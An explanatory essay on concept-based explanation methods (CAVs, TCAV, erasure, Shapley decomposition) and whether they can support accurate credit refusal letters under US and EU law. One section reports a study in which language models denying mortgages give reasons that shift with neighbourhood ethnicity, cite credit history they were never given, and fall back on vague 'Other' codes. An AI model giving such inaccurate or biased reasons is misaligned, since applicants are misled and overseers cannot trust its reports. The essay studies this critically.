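One way to test for use is to erase a concept from the activations and see whether the network's predictions get worse. In its simplest form, erasure subtracts everything that lies along the CAV:

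a_erased = a − (a · v) v

The photographer's activation of (4, 5) becomes (0.16, −0.12), and the nurse's activation of (3, 2) becomes (0.96, −0.72). The classifier for irregular income now gives both women a total of 0, so it can't tell them apart. More elaborate versions search for a projection that prevents every linear classifier, not just this one, from detecting irregular income.

*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) used such a version on LEGAL-BERT, a model that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Given the facts of a case, the model predicts for each article of the human rights convention whether the applicant invoked it successfully, invoked it unsuccessfully or did not invoke it. The researchers erased 27 legal concepts from the model's last hidden layer, one at a time. Seven were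 types of legal argument, which experts had marked in 373 decisions. The other 20 were factors that matter to the right to a fair trial, marked in 735 cases.

The model had encoded one factor that a lawyer would consider relevant, but it predicted about as well after that factor was erased. On the test cases for the 20 factors, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.35 for violations and 0.39 for complaints that the Court rejected. A classifier could recognise the factor fairly well, with an F1 of 0.63. Erasing the factor reduced the classifier's F1 to 0, while the model scored 0.36 for violations and 0.37 for rejected complaints.

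Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning, but their experiment supports this less firmly than the headline result suggests. For 11 of the 20 factors, the classifier's F1 on the test cases was 0 even before the erasure, so there was little to erase. The largest fall they report, from 0.39 to 0.13 for rejected complaints, is two thirds of the original score, though they found it statistically insignificant. Erasure may not have caused this fall, which occurred with the argument types, because the score ended up between 0.13 and 0.20 whichever type the researchers removed, and the 0.39 seems to belong to the other set of cases.

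If a lender erased "irregular income" in this experiment and the network's predictions were as good as before, the network might still have used the concept, because other information, such as the word "freelance" in payment descriptions, could serve equally well. If the lender also refitted the later layers after the erasure, it would learn whether a network can predict well without the concept, but this would not establish whether the original network used it.

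### Patterns that exist only in the test data

A classifier can also pick up a pattern from the examples used to examine the network. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ICON decomposition* with a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They inserted a microscope lens into some of the test photographs, mostly pictures of melanoma. The lens did not appear in the training photographs, so the network could not have learned to treat it as a sign of cancer.

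The researchers then raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear classifier assigned to the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12 percent of the total for all concepts. Two kinds of CAV gave the lens high scores at every level of correlation. A lender could make the same mistake by testing its network on a sample in which most people with income gaps had defaulted.

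ICON, the method Rane and colleagues propose, examines all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the outcome, and assigns any overlap between two of them to the one that contributes more. ICON attributed less than 1 percent of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. When the researchers trained other networks on pictures with the lens, its share rose with the networks' reliance on it, to as much as 43 percent at the output.

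This improves substantially on testing each concept separately, but ICON still measures what the activations contain across many inputs. It would not show that irregular income raised the photographer's score.

### Different layers and overlapping concepts

In 2024, *Explaining Explainability* identified two more ways in which CAVs can mislead. The first is that a concept's measured influence can change from layer to layer. Nicolson and his co-authors trained a network on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Classifiers recognised the shapes in every layer with more than 93 percent accuracy. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the measured influence of the concept "cross" was positive in one layer and negative in the next.

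To find out how common this is, they defined a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (p − 0.5)|

Here p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is higher than the average for random CAVs. The consistency is 0.5 if the score is above that average in three of four layers, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average consistency was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23 percent of the consistency scores for the artificial pictures and 14 percent of those for the photographs were 0.5 or lower.

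Layers may give different results without any error, because each may represent a different aspect of a concept. Early layers of a credit network might detect single months without a payment, and later ones might detect insecure employment. But a lender that tests six layers and reports only the one that suits it has not established the reason for its decision. The paper recommends testing several layers, and the lender should also disclose the layers that disagree.

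The second problem is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also represents another. In one version of the artificial pictures, triangles were the only red shapes. The network had to find striped triangles, and colour was irrelevant to the task. "Red" nevertheless got high TCAV scores, because its CAV also partly represented "triangle". The network probably did not rely on colour, since it found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures.

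Analysts can look for entanglement by comparing the directions of two CAVs. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. If the CAV for "irregular income" is (0.6, 0.8) and the CAV for "freelancer" is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The lender then has no basis for naming one of these concepts instead of the other. A relative CAV that compares freelancers who have irregular incomes with freelancers who have steady ones may help. But if the network's training data contained hardly any freelancers with steady incomes, the network may never have learned to represent the two concepts separately.

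Poor comparison examples can lower a classifier's accuracy even without entanglement. Nicolson and his co-authors trained classifiers to recognise medical concepts in a skin-cancer network. Accuracy was only 50 to 65 percent with random pictures for comparison, and 60 to 75 percent with pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. For irrelevant details, such as a ruler in the picture, it was 80 to 90 percent, so the concepts a doctor would want in an explanation were harder to locate than these details.

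### Why more examples may not settle the answer

The random examples used to train a CAV also affect the result. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, an analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, from the same network and the same concept. They proved that, under mild conditions, the CAV itself becomes more stable as the number of random examples grows:

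Var(v₁) + Var(v₂) + … ≈ C/N

The left side is the sum of the variances of the CAV's coordinates, which measure how much each coordinate changes from run to run. N is the number of random examples, and C is a constant that depends on the network, the layer and the concept. Using ten times as many examples reduces the variance to about a tenth. Experiments with images, text and a table of incomes confirmed this.

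The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stayed about the same in most of their experiments, however many examples they used. They attribute this largely to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is close to zero. A change in S from −0.001 to 0.001 reverses how TCAV counts such an input.

Borderline applicants also tend to switch sign together, because they share the same CAV. Suppose S is clearly positive for 100 of the lender's 200 refused applicants, clearly negative for 20 and almost zero for 80. In the extreme case, all 80 are positive in one run and negative in the next, so the TCAV score falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

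Schnoor and colleagues, who developed α-TCAV, calculated how bad this can get. For an applicant whose true sensitivity is exactly zero, the vote is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its variance is 1/4. That is the largest variance possible for a number between 0 and 1, and it does not depend on N. Their graded version of the score is

smoothed score = average of Φ(α × S(x)) over the inputs x in the class

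S(x) is the sensitivity for input x, and α sets how sharply the score distinguishes positive from negative values. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to about 0.98 and −2 to about 0.02. A natural choice is α = 1/τ(x), where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across CAVs trained on different examples. If the errors in S are normally distributed and the analyst starts with no view about the sign of the true sensitivity, Φ(S(x)/τ(x)) is the probability that it is positive.

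The photographer's S is 0.4. If its standard deviation is 0.2, her value is Φ(2), or 0.98. Another applicant with an S of 0.02 and the same standard deviation gets Φ(0.1), or 0.54. The original TCAV would count both as 1.

Even this version does not give a stable value in neutral cases, where the true sensitivity is zero. S and τ shrink together as N grows, so their ratio varies as much as before. The graded value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, which is lower than 1/4 but does not shrink with more data. With a fixed α, the value converges to 0.5, but it is no longer a probability.

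The two papers disagree about how to use a limited supply of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among many runs and averaging the TCAV scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller samples make each CAV less accurate and pull the average towards 0.5. They would use all the examples for one CAV and choose α to match the expected average of the separate runs, which reduces the variance by roughly another third. Their argument seems stronger when errors are normally distributed, as they assume, but repeated runs are easier to carry out and explain to an examiner.

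Both remedies only make the answer more stable. In the network that reacts to airline tickets, S is 0.8 for everyone, and a thousand runs would give the same value.

### Choosing examples to get a result

The choice of comparison examples is partly arbitrary, so someone could also misuse it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors*, using a network for small photographs, that a manipulated CAV can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1 at will without changing the network or its predictions.

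A lender has an obvious motive to do this. Suppose honest tests find that its network responds to both irregular income and a proxy for national origin. An altered CAV could make the proxy appear to have no effect, and an outsider who saw only the final scores could not tell. It would help if the lender had to commit to its examples, layers and method before seeing any results, and keep the examples so that someone else could repeat the test.

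### Changing one thing at a time

An analyst can get direct evidence of cause by changing one thing and observing the effect. The lender can do this with the photographer's records. Moving only her client payments lowered her probability of default from 0.27 to 0.22. Suppose that removing her airline tickets, while leaving the gaps in her income, lowers it only to 0.26. The gaps then had an effect that the tickets do not explain, and the gaps account for 0.05 of the 0.07 by which she exceeded the limit.

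This is better evidence for a letter than any score based on a CAV, because the lender has changed the thing the letter describes. But the altered records must be ones a real customer could have. If the lender deletes the tickets but not the hotel bills from the same trips, the network may respond to the odd combination.

Interventions on activations need controls. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models use their representations of groups of diseases when they assign a diagnosis to one of 17 categories. The researchers pushed the activations along each concept's direction and, as controls, along random directions with the same strength and along directions derived from notes with shuffled labels. Pushing along the real directions improved the answers in all 11 models. The effect grew with the strength of the push and then declined, so a lender that tried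 only one strength could miss a real effect.

For several concepts at once, researchers can borrow mediation analysis from economics and medicine. It divides the difference between two outcomes by the route through which it arose. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use this version:

TE = DE + IE₁ + IE₂ + … + IE_μ

TE is the total effect. Each numbered IE is an indirect effect, the part that passes through one named concept. IE_μ is the part that arises because concepts influence one another, and DE, the direct effect, passes through none of the named concepts. Suppose a refused applicant's score is 1.0 higher than an approved applicant's. Irregular income might account for 0.5, overdrafts for 0.2 and their interaction for 0.1, which leaves a direct effect of 0.2 that the lender can't attribute to any named concept.

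Rountree and colleagues also use these effects to train a network. They attach new layers to an existing network and penalise them when an absent concept affects the output, when the present concepts do not add up to the correct output, and when the separate contributions do not add up to the total. The output depends only on the concepts, so the direct effect is zero by design. They tested this on flying, driving and bird recognition, not on credit decisions.

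As with a bottleneck added to a trained network, the lender would have to use the new model for its decisions. Rountree and colleagues stress that the effects are those of the network's internal representations, not of the facts in the input. If leakage has mixed airline tickets into the representation labelled "irregular income", the analysis will attribute the effect of airline tickets to irregular income.

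### Tests with known answers

Lenders could also publish how often their explanation method is wrong. To measure this, they need networks for which they already know which concepts the network used. Rane and colleagues built such a test using a program that draws simple pictures from known causes. They trained 90 networks on the pictures and compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear classifiers and two kinds of CAV. Their error measure is roughly the share of importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts.

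ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing methods. At the output, an older statistical method did slightly better than ICON. So even the best method misplaced about a fifth to a third of the importance in the inner layers, under conditions the researchers controlled.

The share of false reasons in a lender's letters can be higher than its method's false-alarm rate. Suppose the method detects 90 percent of the concepts that raised an applicant's score and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that did not. If the lender tests 100 concepts, 30 of which raised the score, the method flags 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. About one in five of the reasons in the letters would then be false, twice the false-alarm rate.

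### What the lender could truthfully write

The photographer's lender could support a different sentence with each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Sentence that the lender could defend |
|---|---|
| An accurate classifier | "Our system's calculations contained information about whether your income was irregular." |
| TCAV scores averaged over many runs | "For most people we refuse, the estimated risk rises in a direction that we associate with irregular income." |
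| Her own smoothed value of 0.98 | "Your estimated risk very probably rises in that direction too." |
| Worse predictions after erasure | "Our system predicts defaults less well without this information." |
| Her records with regular client payments | "The gaps in your income raised your estimated risk from 22 to 27 percent." |
| A published error rate | "In tests with known answers, about one in five reasons of this kind was false." |

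Only the sentence about the gaps in her income gives a reason she was refused. The others may interest an examiner, but most applicants would misread them as reasons. The error rate gives the lender grounds to improve its method, or to check each reason with changed records before sending the letter, but it does not make a false letter accurate.

### Reasons that a language model gives for itself

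A lender could instead ask a language model to decide on an application and state its reasons in plain English, which would require no CAVs or labelled examples. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such reasons can be trusted in mortgage lending.

The researchers took real loan applications that American lenders had refused in 2023 and made two versions of each, giving 8,373 pairs. The applicant's income, debts, loan and property value relative to the loan were the same in both versions. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Four language models had to approve or deny each application and select the reasons for any denial from the nine standard codes that lenders report to the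 government.

Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The researchers studied the reasons separately by looking only at pairs where a model had denied both versions. Any systematic difference in the reasons must then come from the neighbourhood.

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, cited collateral for 39.7 percent of denied applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, and for 25.4 percent of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a white one. The loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions, so the collateral itself could explain at best part of why the model cited it.

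The figures for credit history are worse. The models received no credit data, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history for 52.6 percent of denied applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and for 45.9 percent of the white versions. A lender that copied this reason into a letter would be citing a factor it had no information about. If it argued that the model had inferred a poor credit history from the neighbourhood, it would in effect be admitting that it had used a proxy for race.

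When the researchers told the models to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the vague reason "Other" became more common for minority neighbourhoods. The number of comparisons in which it was significantly more frequent for them rose from 20 to 35 out of 60. Agarwal and colleagues note that "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

Mistral-7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent, compared with 7.7 percent when the neighbourhood was white.

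All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not prompt them in the chat format that most had been trained on. The prompts also lacked information that underwriters normally have, such as credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Larger models might do better, but a lender would have to test them before relying on the reasons they give.

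The lender could use the same method as for the photographer. If a model's explanation for a denial is collateral, the lender can increase the value of the property in the application and change nothing else. If the model still denies the loan with the same explanation when the property is worth five times the loan, the lender should not put that reason in a letter.

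## Which reasons are stated and which are left out

A refusal letter can mislead by leaving out a reason, even if every reason it gives is true. The photographer's lender may have shown, by changing her records, that irregular income raised her score, but another factor may have raised it more. The comments to Regulation B forbid the lender to omit a principal reason, so it also has to know which reasons its letter leaves out. Those omissions depend on which concepts the lender tested and how it ranked the ones that mattered.

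A lender that tests ten concepts can report only those ten. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from sufficient to explain a network's predictions. They also warn that concepts suggested by people can reflect confirmation bias. For example, credit staff who consider irregular income risky will propose testing it, but they probably won't propose testing airline tickets.

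### How complete the list is

Completeness is how fully the listed concepts account for a network's output. To measure it, Yeh and colleagues reduce each activation to a few scores, one for how closely it aligns with each concept's direction. They then train a small network to rebuild the activation from these scores alone, and feed the rebuilt activation into the original network's later layers.

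completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose the lender tests its network on past borrowers, half of whom defaulted. Guessing would be right for 50 percent of them, and the network is right for 80 percent. Using only irregular income, overdrafts and rising card debt, the network is right for 68 percent. The list therefore accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points that the network gains over guessing, so its completeness is 0.6.

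A lender whose list of concepts has a completeness of 0.6 may have found more or less than 60 percent of them. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, with each concept present half the time. If there are ten concepts, the full list has a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the tenth always determines whether the number is odd. A credit network is unlikely to be this extreme, but if it treats income gaps differently for people with savings, a list without savings could score much lower than the lender expects.

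Another weakness of the formula for refusal letters is that it counts how often predictions match what borrowers did. Predictions made from the concepts could therefore be right as often as the network's, but about different people. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* instead measures how closely the concepts can reproduce the network's own scores. Its completeness error is the typical difference (the root mean square) between the network's scores and the closest scores that can be calculated from the concepts. This measure suits a lender better because the lender has to explain the score it used, whether or not that score was a good prediction.

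Nobody can try every possible calculation, but the scores from the rebuilt activations give an upper limit on the error. In tests on a network for photographs, the best alternatives the researchers found reduced the error by at most about 9 percent.

Concept contributions can add up exactly to a score and still explain the wrong decision. If the rebuilding step and the later layers only take weighted sums, the contributions add up to the score from the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the actual score. The photographer was refused with a score of −0.99. If the rebuilt activation gave −1.60, the default probability would be 0.17, below the limit of 0.20, and the contributions would explain an approval instead of the refusal.

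Completeness also does not measure whether people can understand the concepts. A lender that listed every number in the layer as a separate concept would have a completeness error of zero but no understandable reason to give the applicant in a letter.

### What to do with the remainder

To explain a refusal in a letter, the lender needs to know how much its concepts leave unexplained for that applicant. The photographer's refusal score was 1.0 higher than the approved taxi driver's, and irregular income accounted for 0.56 of this difference. Suppose overdrafts account for another 0.20 and card debt for 0.14. The concepts then leave 0.10 unexplained, which is less than any of the three accounts for.

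A small remainder does not prove that the list of reasons is complete, because unnamed patterns can offset one another. If frequent travel added 0.50 to her score and a long history with the bank subtracted 0.40, the remainder would also be 0.10, but the lender would have left out its second most important reason. A large remainder is still a clear warning that the list is incomplete.

An American lender can't describe the remainder only as "other factors", and a European one should probably disclose it. Either could look for patterns shared by applicants with large remainders and test them as new concepts, though it would also have to name them accurately. This would improve later letters but might come too late for the photographer, whom the lender must answer within 30 days.

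In her case, the lender could bar the network from refusing anyone whose remainder is larger than the smallest reason in the letter. A loan officer would decide these cases without using the score, and the letter would contain the officer's reasons. The lender would have more work, but it chose the network, and this seems fairer than leaving applicants with partial explanations.

### An innocent name for a protected trait

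A listed concept's name can also hide what the network responds to. Suppose the network raises the scores of people who regularly send money abroad, as many immigrants do to support relatives. Nobody proposed this as a concept, but the lender tested "high fixed monthly payments" using examples that happened to be mostly people who send money abroad. The resulting concept activation vector therefore represents both traits.

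Suppose two loan applicants each have a fixed payment of 400 a month. One sends the money to her parents in another country, and the other spends it on a car lease. The lender finds that "high fixed monthly payments" added 0.5 to the first applicant's refusal score and 0.1 to the second's. The phrase describes both applicants, but most of the effect on the first applicant's score comes from where the money goes, which is a proxy for national origin.

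The lender can check this by replacing the transfers in her records with lease payments of the same amount. If her score falls by 0.4, the size of the payments accounts for only 0.1. But someone has to suspect the problem first, and a completeness test could make that less likely. The mixed vector contains more information about the score than an accurate one would, so a lender that chose its concepts only for completeness might prefer it.

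FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports a concern that machine-learning models could in effect "reverse engineer" race from other data.

Finding the stand-in may not be enough to remove it. FinRegLab tested the traditional remedy of identifying the few features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then dropping or adjusting them. This made the models less accurate, with little or no improvement in fairness. Automated searches through many alternative models reduced the gaps more, with less loss of accuracy, and did not require explaining the original model first. A lender could therefore use a concept test to find a problem that it can only solve by switching to a different network.

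### Choosing the most convenient explanation

Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a lender that has refused someone may prefer the one that is hardest to dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc methods give the lender ample opportunity to choose such an explanation. In their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and many different summaries of it are defensible. The lender can influence the summary by choosing the method, settings, model and comparison data, without doing anything an outsider could call cheating.

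Their experiments support this. When they applied four explanation methods to one prediction about one person, one method attributed the prediction strongly to the first of 12 features, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. Each applicant in the German credit data, which Elhadri and colleagues also used, had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. The CJEU has since suggested that a counterfactual can be a sufficient explanation, so a European lender may be able to pick the one that reveals least.

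Explanations also depend on the choice of model and comparison data. When Bordt and colleagues used one credit model to generate counterfactuals for a typical applicant, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. In an artificial example with two population groups, they moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another just by changing the comparison data from one group to both.

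These experiments concern features in tables. With concept-based methods, the lender also chooses the concepts, their names, the examples and the network layer.

Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to models that are readable by design, although they know of no research that tests this when the parties' interests conflict. They also accept that simple checks can rule out some bad explanation methods, such as those whose results do not depend on the model.

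Tests of commercial tools give some reason to be less pessimistic. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a project by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, evaluated tools from seven companies along with several free ones. They used credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and built four models, from a logistic regression with just over 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. Four of the companies also supplied models of their own. The researchers judged the tools by three criteria:

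- fidelity, the ability to identify features that really relate to a prediction
- consistency, the extent to which different tools identify the same features
- usability, which includes whether the information helps consumers improve their chances of approval

Some tools reliably identified important features even in complex models, but none was best at every task. The project also concluded that researchers can evaluate such tools without knowing the "true" explanation. These findings weaken the claim that an examiner has no basis for rejecting a lender's method. They do not show that the better tools would give the photographer the same reasons. Because all the tools worked with recorded features, the results also may not carry over to concepts.

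Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query a model should test it directly and ignore the lender's explanations. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it doesn't help someone check whether a particular letter is accurate. The applicant is entitled to that letter but can't query the network herself.

### Grouping inputs into reasons

The lender must also decide which of the factors that raised a score to list. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for this, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. The photographer's −0.99 is on the same log-odds scale.

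The lender uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's score among the factors. The software switches the factors one at a time from one applicant's values to the other's. Each factor's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the score when that factor is switched, over all possible orders. The contributions always add up to the full difference, and the lender states the largest ones as its reasons.

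Nair and colleagues tested this on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. Several features measured nearly the same thing, so the researchers also combined them into five groups. For one refused applicant, whose estimated probability of default was 86 percent, the main contributions were:

| Feature | Share of the difference | Group | Share when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days past due | 31.3% | Past-due debt | 75.7% |
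| Amount past due | 28.9% | Past-due debt | |
| Accounts 60 days past due | 16.6% | Past-due debt | |
| Age of oldest credit | 26.5% | Credit age | 30.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because other features lowered her score. Without grouping, a letter with four reasons would mention past-due debt three times. Grouping also prevents the software from scoring people who could not exist, such as someone with four accounts past due who owes nothing on them.

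The disadvantage of using groups is that the lender may not know which reason to write. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a group that contains a customer's credit card balance, limit and utilization (the share of the limit in use). If this group contributes most, the reason could be a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

Grouping could also work for raw transactions. Treating the photographer's 1,800 transactions as separate factors would require 2¹⁸⁰⁰ scores, a number with 542 digits. But the lender could sort them into four groups (client payments, overdraft fees, card interest and everything else), which would require only 16 scores. The groups are made of recorded inputs, so they fit even the narrow reading of "factor", and they leave no remainder because every transaction belongs to one. If "everything else" contributed most, the lender would at least know that its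 three named groups were not enough.

However, she cannot tell from "client payments" whether the payments were too small or too irregular. Switching one group at a time can also produce an inconsistent account, with steady client payments but overdraft fees from months when no client paid. Concepts could help with the first problem by describing what about the leading group raised her score.

### Two factors that count only together

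Shanklin and colleagues show that Baseline Shapley can leave out the factors an applicant would most want to know about. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

In half of all orders, the software switches credit history before utilization. Credit history then adds nothing, and utilization adds the full 4. In the other half, the order and the contributions are reversed, so each factor gets an average of 2.

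| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would cite delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the limit and the credit bureau has misreported her utilization. Correcting that one entry would get her the loan, but nothing in the letter would prompt her to check it. If she removed the delinquency instead, the lender would still refuse her.

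Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that affected the result. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so this method gives each factor a value of zero. Baseline Shapley would sensibly give each a value of 2.

Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement. They point out that the regulation does not settle whether the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the difference or those whose correction would help most. A cautious lender could rank the factors both ways and list any that rank high on either. In this example it would list all four, which is within the number the CFPB considers useful.

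### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

The same example shows why a lender can't decide which reason to state simply by choosing the most faithful explanation, since measures of faithfulness can disagree. Suppose its letter may contain only one reason, either "short credit history" or "delinquency". One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the score falls without the stated factor. Credit history does better on this measure, because the score falls by 4 without it and by 3 without delinquency. Another measure, sufficiency, is how much of the score the stated factor produces by itself. Delinquency does better here, because a short credit history alone adds nothing.

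Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third, which tests whether the numerical contributions predict changes in the score, can each contradict the others about which of two explanations is better. They argue that "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete requirement, not that faithfulness is meaningless or that two of the measures are wrong. To complete the requirement, someone must specify which claim in the explanation is being tested, which comparisons test it and how to combine the results, and the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. A lender that advertises "95 percent faithful" explanations has therefore said little unless it names the measure and justifies using it for refusal letters.

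They also show that the Wells Fargo procedure always selects the letter that scores highest on one measure of faithfulness, so an examiner would learn nothing new from a perfect result on that measure.

### Which applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues conclude more firmly that the reference applicant should be an approved applicant close to the cutoff. Their reasons are that the letter explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, that one of the CFPB's two example methods uses applicants who barely passed, and that applicants want to know where they fell short.

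An example from Nair and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the reference applicant is far below the limit. The limit was a default probability of 25 percent, and the reference applicant's was 1.6 percent. One refused applicant, at 29.4 percent, was only 0.22 above the limit in log-odds but 3.24 above the reference applicant. The procedure divided up the full 3.24, so it mostly explained why she was not an exceptionally safe customer, rather than why she exceeded the limit.

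Even among people who narrowly passed, the choice of whom to compare a refused applicant with can change the leading reason for the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov found this in October 2026 with simulated credit bureau records and gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees. They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One set was a random sample, and the other contained those whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason differed between the two sets for 32 percent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, because with the same reference applicants, the model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason in 93 percent of cases.

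One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53 percent of her credit card limit. Compared with the random sample, her delinquency contributed 1.87 and her card use −0.07. The similar applicants had all been delinquent too, but on average they used only 27 percent of their limits. Compared with them, her delinquency contributed 0.61 and her card use 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large. A letter based on either comparison would still have followed the advice to compare her with people who just passed.

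Their main proposal, conditional weight of evidence, needs no reference applicant. It measures how much a characteristic changes the log-odds of default once the lender knows everything else about the person:

conditional weight of evidence = log-odds of default given the full record − log-odds given the record without the characteristic

If the rest of someone's record implies a 10 percent risk and learning their utilization raises this to 20 percent, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81.

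Conditional weight of evidence can show a credit analyst whether a characteristic counts for or against a particular applicant, whereas a traditional scorecard gives the characteristic the same value for everyone. But Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it is not a reason for refusal, because it describes the risk of default and not the gap between the applicant's score and a passing one. It can also miss obvious reasons. If two fields record the same missed payment, both get a value of zero, because neither adds anything once the lender knows the other.

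### Ranking concepts instead of features

Ranking concepts by importance has the same problems as ranking features. How much irregular income contributes to the photographer's score depends on the reference applicant. Two overlapping concepts, such as "irregular income" and "freelancer", can each seem unimportant if the lender removes only one at a time.

Shapley values also have these difficulties when the factors are concepts. Yeh and colleagues use them to divide the completeness score among the concepts on a list, a method they call ConceptSHAP. In their odd-number example with ten concepts, each concept would get a score of 0.1, which looks minor, although leaving out any one of them reduces completeness from 1 to 0.

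Concepts also make it easier to manipulate the ranking, because the lender decides how broad each one is. The photographer's largest contributions were 0.56 for irregular income, 0.20 for overdrafts and 0.14 for card debt. If the lender replaced "irregular income" with "late client payments", "months without clients" and "seasonal work", these might contribute 0.19, 0.19 and 0.18. Overdrafts would then become the main reason, although neither her account nor the network had changed. A lender can also manipulate the ranking by regrouping features, but it can't divide them more finely than the recorded inputs allow. A lender that has to commit to its examples and layers in advance should therefore have to commit to its concepts too.

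## Contesting a decision and justifying it

A lender can give the photographer the right reasons for refusing her, in the right order, and still leave her unable to do anything about the decision. For example, "irregular income" may explain the refusal without giving her grounds to challenge it. An explanation also does not show that the lender was entitled to refuse her.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate several purposes of explanations. Information makes a decision contestable if the person can use it as a basis for demanding that the company revoke the decision. Recourse is advice on getting a different decision next time. Justification concerns whether the company should use the model at all, for example whether it is reliable and fair. For the photographer, these might look as follows:

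| Purpose | Example | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gaps in her income raised her estimated risk from 22 to 27 percent. | The lender |
| Contest | A client did pay her in one of the five months that the lender counted as gaps. | The photographer |
| Recourse | A monthly retainer from a client would get her the loan next time. | The lender |
| Justification | The network predicts defaults reliably, including those of freelancers. | The lender, mainly to its supervisors |

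### From a right to contest to a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions but does not mention explanations. Mostowy argues that it implies a right to one:

1. Article 22(3) gives people a right to contest an automated decision.
2. Contesting a decision means appealing against it, not merely disagreeing.
3. Nobody can appeal effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.
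4. A general description of the system does not contain those reasons.
5. The right to contest therefore includes a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

For the third step, Mostowy relies on the European Court of Human Rights, which requires courts to give reasons so that the losing party can appeal. For the fourth, Mostowy argues by comparison that if a court justified a judgment by describing how the justice system works, the loser would have nothing to appeal against.

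The history of Article 22 also supports the argument. When the European Commission proposed the GDPR's predecessor in 1990, it worried that automatic profiling would deprive people of influence over decisions about them. In 1992 it added that officials might defer too readily to software that looked objective. The predecessor mentioned only arrangements that let people put their point of view, and the GDPR added the right to contest a decision.

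Selbst and Powles, by contrast, thought that Article 22 created no right to an explanation and that Article 15 was enough. The CJEU has since recognised a right to an individual explanation under Article 15, so Mostowy's argument now matters mainly for the form an explanation should take.

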